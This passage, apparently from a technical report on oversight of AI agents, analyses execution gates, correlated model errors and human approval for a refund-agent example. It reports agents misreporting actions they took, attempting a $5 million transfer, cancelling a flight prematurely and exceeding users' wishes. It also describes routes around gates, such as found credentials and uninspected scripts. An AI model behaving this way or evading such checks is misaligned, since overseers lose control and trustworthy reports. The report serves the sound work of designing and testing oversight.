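| Harmful proposals tested | 280 | 2,500 |
| Blocked | 277 by default, 280 at maximum security | 2,500 |
| Valid proposals tested | 50 | 7,500 |
| Wrongly refused | 0 by default, 18 at maximum security | 0 |
| Median delay | Under 1 millisecond for fixed rules, about 2 seconds for the classifier or the second model | 12.4 milliseconds |

Parallax's fixed rules stopped only 43 of the 280 harmful proposals. The pattern matching and classifier stopped 163, the second model stopped 73, and a simulated person stopped one. Most of the protection therefore comes from later tiers, two of which include models that can make mistakes. At maximum security, the classifier caused 14 of the 18 wrong refusals. It was trained on text written to manipulate models, and it misclassified ordinary emails and file changes as attacks.

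Fokou found gaps in the first set of rules during testing, including unprotected password files, and closed them before the reported run. The result therefore partly measures how well the rules fit these particular tests. The sample also had only 50 valid actions, so zero wrong refusals is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

In He and Yu's simulation, 2,325 of the unsafe proposals broke a policy and the other 175 contradicted the measurements. The test contained no unsafe proposal that complied with policy and agreed with the measurements, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a gate would catch the errors that are hardest to detect.

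Both tests used deliberately harmful proposals, so neither measured how many accidental errors the gate would catch during an agent's normal work. A second model that evaluates an action without access to the task, as in Parallax, cannot detect that an agent is deleting the wrong one of two ordinary files.

### Tests on ordinary mistakes

Reddy and colleagues tested ordinary mistakes on a benchmark of simulated airline customer service. The benchmark's booking tools carry out any well-formed command, even one the airline's policy forbids. With the older model GPT-4o-mini, 78% of failures left wrong data in the booking system without any error message.

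Four simple rules raised the share of tasks completed from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from a rule about which bookings a customer may cancel. It blocked 161 commands, all correctly. A rule about baggage blocked 42, only two of them correctly. In a single test, the same four rules raised GPT-5.2's completion rate from 61.2% to 71.6%.

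When errors are rare, a rule can stop more valid actions than wrong ones. Suppose the shop's agent approves 500 refunds a day, ten of them wrong. If a rule stops four of the wrong refunds and 1% of the 490 valid ones, it stops about five valid refunds a day along with the four wrong ones.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules, then used ordinary code to check the rules for defects. The share of the agent's changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the same airline benchmark and from 30.8% to 6.9% on a retail version. Under a looser reading of when customers must confirm a change, the starting figures are lower, at 36.8% and 13.6%, but both still fall. With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes but completed no fewer tasks.

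### How the gate itself fails

Of the 40 violations that remained in the retail test, 39 came from missing rules or from rules that did not cover all the right tools. Twenty-one fell under two parts of the policy that the gate had no rule for, including the one on where a refund may go. The shop's gate also lacks that rule. It checks the order and the amount but not the destination, so it would allow a refund to the wrong card.

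Rules can also block legitimate work. The retail policy requires agents to verify a customer's identity first, and one draft rule blocked every tool until they had done so, including the tools that verify identity. Another draft, for a phone company, was meant to allow payment requests only for overdue bills, but it blocked those requests and allowed the others. Yu and colleagues found that it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful recorded conversations. Replaying old cases through a new rule is an easy way to find such errors before the rule affects anyone.

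Outdated information can cause errors in the gate as well as in the agent. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a gate that read permissions from a saved copy allowed actions after someone had withdrawn permission for them.

The gate can also crash. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the decision module or the simple controller stops running, the machine is no longer safe. Reddy and colleagues' gate allows a command when the gate's code fails, which avoids unnecessary refusals but lets the agent continue without protection. For refunds, refusing is the better default because a late payment is easier to correct than a wrong one. Parallax blocks actions on errors, but if its classifier was never installed, it still starts after a single warning.

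Yu and colleagues point out that a rule's wording affects what happens when a fact is missing. If the refund record is unavailable, a gate with the rule "refuse if the order has a refund" will pay, but one with the rule "pay only if the record shows no refund" won't.

Finally, a gate only works if the agent can't go around it. He and Yu's proof that every executed action satisfies the policies assumes that actions can't be executed any other way, so only the gate may hold credentials that can change anything. PocketOS's agent found such a credential in an unrelated file, so a gate on its normal tools would not have stopped it from using the credential directly.

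An agent can also get around the rules by using a permitted tool. Parallax checks the command that runs a script but not the script's contents, so an agent could write a faulty script, run it and do damage that the gate would have blocked as a direct command. Each time it starts, Parallax tests some other routes by having the agent's process try to write a file, read a known file and connect to a forbidden address. If any attempt succeeds, Parallax does not run.

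## Second checks, and why models share mistakes

The shop's execution gate pays any refund that satisfies its rules, even if the agent has mistaken a complaint about a coat's colour for a report of damage. A second model could catch that error by reading the customer's message again. This check helps less the more often the two models make the same mistake.

### The formula for a second check

Suppose the first model is wrong at rate e. On a fraction s of those errors, the checker makes the same mistake and approves the result. It also misses a fraction m of the remaining errors. Then:

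> remaining error rate = e × (s + (1 − s) × m)

For the refund agent, e is 1%.

| Errors the checker shares (s) | Other errors it misses (m) | Remaining error rate | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | – | 1% | 10 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91% | 9.1 |

The remaining error rate can't fall below e × s, however well the checker catches other errors. Adding another checker with the same blind spots hardly helps. In the 50% case, it would lower the rate only from 0.55% to 0.505%.

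The value of s can also differ between kinds of error. Two models may rarely make the same random slip but both misread an ambiguous clause in the returns policy. For the misreading that cost the shop $100,000, s could be close to 100%.

Like a clerk who authorizes refunds, the checker has to read the customer's message and the order, not only the agent's summary.

### Programs written independently

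Engineers tried to get independent errors from conventional software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority is very rare.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a large test of whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed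 together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such inputs.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

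Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of misstating what the experiment did. The original paper covers one program and concludes only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

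In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Agents from several companies made the same geometry mistake in all three languages, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

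Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, and a group of three that voted failed on 131. One very faulty program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two sound programs could outvote it. The worst group of three failed on 419. Voting removes mistakes that only one member makes, but not mistakes that two members share, because those two outvote the third.

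Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

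### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

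The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the value of s. If the second model is wrong on half of the first one's errors and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, s is 30%. Refund decisions are less favourable because the shop can only approve or refuse, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

Counting how often models agree overall would exaggerate their similarity, because two accurate models mostly agree by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this:

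> similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 81% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

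Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

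A more accurate model can still be the better choice when it shares more of its mistakes with the checker. If a new model halves e from 1% to 0.5% while s rises from 50% to 70%, the floor e × s falls from 0.5% to 0.35%. But the checker removes a smaller share of the errors, so a safety calculation that keeps the old value of s would underestimate how many remain.

### Does a different model help?

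Using a checker from another company seems an obvious way to lower s. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. Each model judged whether claims from five datasets were true. The researchers call it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. Its rate is:

> false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

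Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. If the rates are 10% and 5%, models with independent errors would both accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both accept about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its answer. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell. The correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so lowering it modestly has little effect. Differences in accuracy mattered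 more. Using probes instead of the models' answers cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate.

On average, two probes disagreed on only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. A designer choosing between an accurate checker and a merely different one should therefore measure both on real cases.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If two models accept both, they share at least one error. The shop could ask whether the policy allows a refund and then whether it rules one out. The test can't detect a model that misreads the policy the same way both times, because its answers don't contradict each other.

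The models in that experiment answered without reasoning first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared models that differ much more in how they reach an answer. Two are decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The other three are language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that reason before they answer. All five graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against the same written criteria, on 5,003 items that people had already graded.

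The researchers then picked 84 of the errors that each decision model had been most confident about, and looked at what the three language models had answered.

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeat its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected figures are high because the language models often gave the same wrong answers on comparable items. The samples contain only the most confident errors, so they don't give a typical value of s. Some of the "errors" are also debatable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human graders, 62 were on items where the graders disagreed.

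These overlaps limited how much combining the models helped. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to one of the three language models. The system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. It often saved money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the decision model. The decision model's confident mistakes are not passed on, but the language model would usually have repeated them anyway.

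### Checks that no agent carries out

A second check can also fail because no agent runs it. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues had single agents and teams build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Each team had eight coders and a manager who divided the work. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

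With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five or less with the two least capable ones. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, found fewer of its harmful results and were less likely to try to fix them. These three differences statistically explained 84% of the gap.

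Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. It worked better to name one of the coders as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the complete program and allowed to change any file. The table shows average gains across the five models.

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
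| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 points |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points |

On a second task, a news recommender, the lead and the specification each helped inconsistently when used alone, and using both was again the most reliable. The three behaviours explained the gap less well on this task.

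All the models were Anthropic's. The two goals also conflicted, so a low score partly reflects a choice to save money, not just an oversight. Still, the result suggests that one component should have explicit responsibility for the final outcome. In the shop, one agent might check the amount of each refund and another the wording of each reply, but if none compares the day's refunds with the coats returned, m is 100% for errors that only this comparison would reveal.

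### One fault in many deployments

Shared errors become more serious when many organisations run the same model, because a faulty update can cause the same mistake at all of them on the same day. Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding more deployments does not reduce this risk.

In their model, each deployment has its own losses, which average μ. With probability p, a shared fault also strikes, costing every deployment a further M. To describe bad days, they use expected shortfall, the average loss over a chosen worst share of days, here called w. As the number of deployments grows, the expected shortfall per deployment approaches:

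> M × p / w + μ

This holds when p is no larger than w. The proof relies on averaging. Separate losses cancel out across a large group of deployments, since some do better than usual while others do worse. The shared loss affects all of them at once, so it remains in the average. The number of deployments does not appear in the formula.

Suppose many shops use refund agents, and ordinary errors cost each shop $2,000 a day. On 1% of days, a fault adds 100 wrong refunds, which cost another $20,000. The table gives the average daily loss per shop.

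| Arrangement | All days | Worst 5% of days | Worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shop has its own separate faults | $2,200 | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| All shops share one model and its faults | $2,200 | $6,000 | $22,000 |
| Half the shops use a second model with separate faults | $2,200 | $6,000 | $12,100 |

The ordinary average is the same in every row, so it doesn't reveal the shared risk. Adding a second model doesn't change the average for the worst 5% of days, because faults occur on twice as many days but affect half as many shops. It does nearly halve the loss on the very worst days, provided the two models' faults are separate.

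Besides preventing the fault, designers can limit how many deployments it affects at once. For example, if shops adopt a new model version in different weeks, a faulty update won't reach them all on the same day. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that even agents with different models and independent faults can create a common risk if they respond to each other more strongly under stress.

### Where independence can come from

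A check is more likely to catch the agent's errors if it uses information that the agent didn't have, or reaches its result in another way. In the shop, the options would be:

| Second check | In the shop | How it can still fail together with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | The agent reads the claim twice | It repeats any misreading that isn't a random slip |
| A different model | Another company's model reads the same message | The wording misleads both models |
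| Other data | A program looks up the courier's damage report | The courier copied the customer's description |
| Another sensor | A warehouse camera photographs the returned coat | The damage happened on the way back |
| A test against the world | The shop compares refunds paid with coats received | The agent wrongly told customers to keep the coat |
| Ordinary code | A rule refuses refunds on undamaged sale items | The agent wrongly records the coat as damaged |
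| A person | A clerk reads the message and the order | The clerk relies on the agent's summary |

The courier's report and the returned coat are more independent checks than another model reading the same message, because they provide evidence about the coat itself. They also cost more or take longer, so the shop might use them only for expensive orders.

The shop can measure how well a checker works without separating s from m. It gives the checker cases where the agent was wrong and counts how many the checker approves. If the checker approves 55 of 100, the 1% error rate falls to 0.55%. The test should use the agent's real mistakes, because a checker may easily catch invented errors that the agent would never make. The shop needs to find those mistakes by auditing random cases by hand. Otherwise the sample will contain mostly obvious errors and make the checker look better than it is.

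### Disagreement as a reason to stop

Knight and Leveson describe two safety systems that compare the outputs of two programs without determining which is right. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two separately written programs on different processors. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to continue and land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

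A refund can also wait while a clerk reviews it. Suppose the agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and the checker shares half of those errors, misses 10% of the rest and wrongly objects to 2% of correct decisions. Of 1,000 decisions a day, the checker stops about 4.5 wrong ones and 20 correct ones, so the clerk has about 24 cases to decide instead of 1,000.

The two models still agree on 5.5 wrong decisions a day. If each one costs $200, the shop may accept that loss. But before running a command that deletes the customer database, the shop should require both agreement between the models and a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

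## Human decisions on uncertain and high-impact actions

When the shop's refund agent and its checker disagree, a clerk decides. This takes time and money, and clerks miss errors too. The shop therefore has to choose which decisions to send to a clerk, and present them so that the clerk is likely to notice a mistake.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead anyway, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and k the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the shop pays k and still loses p × L × (1 − c), because the reviewer misses some errors. A review is therefore cheaper when:

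> k + p × L × (1 − c) < p × L

Rearranging gives the rule:

> ask if p × L × c > k

Suppose a review costs $4 and the clerk catches 80% of errors. Then p × L has to exceed $4 / 0.8, or $5.

| Action | Loss if wrong | A review pays if the probability of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Small refund | $20 | 25% |
| Ordinary refund | $200 | 2.5% |
| Large refund | $2,000 | 0.25% |
| Deleting the customer database | $1 million | 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000 |

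The agent decides 1,000 claims a day and gets 1% wrong. Reviewing every decision would cost $4,000 a day and save only $1,600. But suppose the agent is unsure about 100 of the claims, and these include six of the day's ten errors. Reviewing just those 100 would cost $400 and save $960.

For the database, the shop should require human approval for every deletion. It would need to see about 600,000 correct deletions in a row to show with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below 1 in 200,000.

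Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. If the clerk wrongly refuses 2% of valid refunds and each refusal costs the shop $50 in lost business, the threshold for a $200 refund rises from 2.5% to 3.1%.

### When the model's stated confidence is wrong

The rule needs a value for p, and the easiest source is the model's own estimate. The table shows what happens to a $200 refund when that estimate is wrong.

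| Model's stated chance of error | True chance of error | Does the shop ask? | What a review would save, minus its $4 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Yes | $4 |
| 10% | 1% | Yes | –$2.40 |
| 2% | 10% | No | $12 |
| 1% | 100% | No | $156 |

The last row covers the misread returns policy. The agent is confident about each of the 100 wrong refunds a day, so the clerk sees none of them. Reviewing them would cost $400 a day and save $16,000.

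The shop can partly correct the model's estimates by comparing them with cases that a clerk has checked. If 10% of the refunds with a stated 2% chance of error turn out to be wrong, the shop can treat a stated 2% as 10%. But this doesn't account for new kinds of misreading that are absent from the checked cases. Designers therefore also need the system to ask a person in some cases regardless of the model's confidence, such as for certain kinds of action or when information is missing.

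### Magentic-UI's action guard

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and edit files. An "action guard" determines when they need the user's approval. Developers label each type of action in advance by whether it is reversible.

| Label | Example in Magentic-UI | What the guard does | Possible example in the shop |
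|---|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the user to approve or reject | Deleting a customer record |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | Has a language model judge whether to ask the user | Sending a customer a message |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | Lets the action run | Reading an order |

The middle label is needed because a click might open a menu or buy a plane ticket. The model that judges these cases can be wrong, so an irreversible click can still go ahead without human review. A wrong "never" label is worse because neither a model nor a person then reviews the action.

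The guard's decision depends only on what an action could do, not on how likely the action is to be wrong. That seems close to what users want. In a study with 12 participants, six thought that adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval, while others wanted approvals for payments, emails and subscriptions. Two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Several found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves.

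Magentic-UI's agents can also ask for help when they get stuck. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 research questions, with a language model simulating a user who had notes on how to solve each one. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Not all of the gain came from those requests, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

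### Whether agents know when to stop

An agent that reliably noticed when it shouldn't act would need less outside control. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice this, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task, while the other differs only in one change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. For example, a policy document might be dated 2024 in the file's own data but 2025 in the official register.

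Each pair has a task the agent should do and one it shouldn't, and the agent scores only if it acts in the first and stops in the second. Always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. Among 17 models, scores ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do, but stopped in only 59.1% of those they shouldn't.

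| Reason to stop | Possible example in the shop | Average score on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A tool is missing or broken | The payment service is down | 61% |
| The consequences are out of proportion | A refund of $20,000 that nobody has specifically approved | 46% |
| Information is missing, ambiguous or conflicting | The customer has two orders and doesn't say which | 40% |
| The instructions contradict each other | "Refund today" and "refund only after the coat arrives" | 33% |

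The agents were no more careful when their actions would change something. They refused or asked in 63.0% of those tasks and in 62.0% of the tasks that only required a report. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only an insufficient balance in the simulated account prevented the payment.

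Seven models also cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A designer can prevent this with a program that blocks the cancellation until the agent has secured the new booking. In another 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it went ahead and then reported that it had not, so a user who read only the report would not know about the action.

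Language models wrote the tasks and environments, though three human annotators each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. Companies have since released newer models, which may score higher. Greater ability alone doesn't guarantee higher scores, because a model that could complete a task was no more likely to stop in the paired version of that task. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at acting but worse at stopping.

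### Pausing when something is missing

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that an agent should pause when a specific requirement of its next action isn't met, however confident it is. They attribute agents' tendency to proceed anyway partly to how developers test them. If a test checks only the final state of a database, an agent that correctly guesses a record number scores as well as one that looks it up. They also cite research showing that some graders give an agent zero points whether it leaks credit card details or declines to act.

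They distinguish three kinds of gap:

| Gap | Example in the shop | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: a required detail is missing | The customer asks for a refund but names no order | Asks for the order number |
| Verification: the system can't confirm a fact or the result of an earlier step | The bank hasn't confirmed the first payment | Checks again within a fixed limit, then hands the case to a clerk |
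| Authority: nobody has approved this binding or high-impact step | The refund is above the agent's limit | States the exact refund and its effects, and asks for approval |

In this design, a program outside the agent checks for these gaps before each tool call. For the authority gap, a separate language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user has approved that particular action.

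They tested the design on 144 simulated scenarios in human resources and IT operations. The correct response was to pause in 120 of them, and in the other 24 the user had already supplied everything the system needed. Each table cell gives the share of hazardous cases the system blocked, followed by the share of valid cases it completed.

| Model | No policy | Written instruction to pause | Checking program |
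|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With the written instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 valid actions, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The program worked much better for most models. Llama was an exception on valid actions, completing 18 of 24 with the program and 22 without any policy.

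Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian wrote the scenarios around the same three gaps that the program checks, so the test doesn't measure other errors. The misread refunds would probably pass, because each names an order that exists and the agent has permission to pay. The authority check also relies on the person who approves an action to notice what is wrong with it.

### How often people catch the error

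Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian trace doubts about human supervision of machines to Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge argued that taking people out of routine work weakens the skills and attention they need when the machine fails.

Some of the largest recent measurements of how often users approve an AI system's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its standard mode, Claude Code asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe.

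An experiment in the later article gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

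The company also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model judges actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. People refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so using both checks in this test would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own data. Anthropic also makes the product that did better. Auto mode also had the lower rate of harm in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because flagged sessions are not a random sample and users may choose different modes for different work.

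If the shop's clerk caught errors as rarely as the testers did, far fewer reviews would pay for themselves.

| Share of errors caught | A $4 review pays if p × L exceeds | Chance of error needed for a $200 refund |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the shop's assumption) | $5 | 2.5% |
| 17% (early in a session) | $24 | 12% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $29 | 15% |
| 5% (after 50 or more requests) | $80 | 40% |

Reviewing a refund is different from reviewing a command, so the shop should mix known wrong refunds into its own clerk's cases and measure the share the clerk catches, c. It should do this at the clerk's normal workload, because every extra question may make the clerk less attentive to the others. The rule treats c as fixed, so the shop will ask too often if it applies the rule to one refund at a time.

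People can also respond to frequent questions by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had skipped permission checks entirely or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

An organisation that finds human review slow may be tempted to remove it. Michigan's unemployment agency went without it from October 2013 to August 2015, while a computer system called MiDAS identified suspected fraud and imposed penalties. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not a language model, but the agency let it act on its own findings.

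The state later re-examined 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the original decision | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

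The higher figure of 93% that is often quoted comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A reversal doesn't always mean the person was entitled to the money. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the people concerned had received benefits they shouldn't have, but hadn't intended to commit fraud.

The error rate was about half as high in cases that involved investigators, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the comparison can't establish how much the investigators helped. Investigators also missed many errors, often because of the agency's own method. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 6,872 reversed cases in which staff had been involved. In 72% of them, the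 agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.

Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits. Averaging those earnings over the quarter makes it look as if the person earned $500 every week, including the weeks of the claim. An investigator who accepts the average reaches the same wrong conclusion as the program. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something it could not have learned by rereading the program's result.

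The agency stopped deciding cases by computer alone in August 2015. Two years later, it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### The dispute over repeated review

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard" (summarised in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He said that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day and stop after weeks of false ones.

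He describes Amazon's alternative as holding the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved the individual steps. Every agent has its own identity, so the logs record which agent acted and for whom. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions. These rules and permissions contain the damage. Holding people responsible may make them more careful when they deploy an agent, but it can't stop a deletion in progress.

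Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon sells services for running agents and would benefit if customers dropped slow human checks. Yet Amazon itself added reviews by senior engineers after problems with AI-assisted changes to its software, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

Other companies defend human checks, particularly for sensitive work. In Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), Goldman Sachs' George Lee says the bank uses human "checkers" because the technology is probabilistic. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want pauses only where proceeding would be dangerous, and want each request to name the specific action, since a general "are you sure?" encourages people to click through.

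These positions conflict less than they seem to. Brandwine criticizes constant approvals in a tight loop, while a senior engineer reviewing a software change sees fewer cases and knows the system. Anthropic's data also suggest that what people are asked to approve matters. Users rejected 3% of requests to run single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

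A workable compromise is to let software handle routine approvals and have people decide the rest. Auto mode hands control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf.

The software that handles routine cases will also miss some errors. In a test by Anthropic, an early version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite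 the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that users carefully review changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves rather than rely on auto mode.

### What the reviewer needs

Suppose the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had first had to ask. A request reading "Delete volume? Yes / No" might well have got a yes, since the volume had the same name in the staging and production environments. A better request would contain:

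| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact action and target | Delete the production volume that holds customers' bookings |
| What nobody can undo | The volume's backups will also disappear from view |
| Why the agent wants to do it | A login failed, and the agent believes that deleting the volume will fix it |
| Why the system is asking | The task covers only staging, but this volume is in production |
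| Evidence | The hosting company's record of the volume |
| Choices | Approve, refuse, change the request or take over |

A program should fill in every part except the agent's reason. The agent apparently believed that the deletion would affect only staging, so its description would have repeated the mistake. Anthropic takes a similar precaution with auto mode. The model that judges each action receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something harmful. A human reviewer may still want the explanation, but should be able to check it against the original records.

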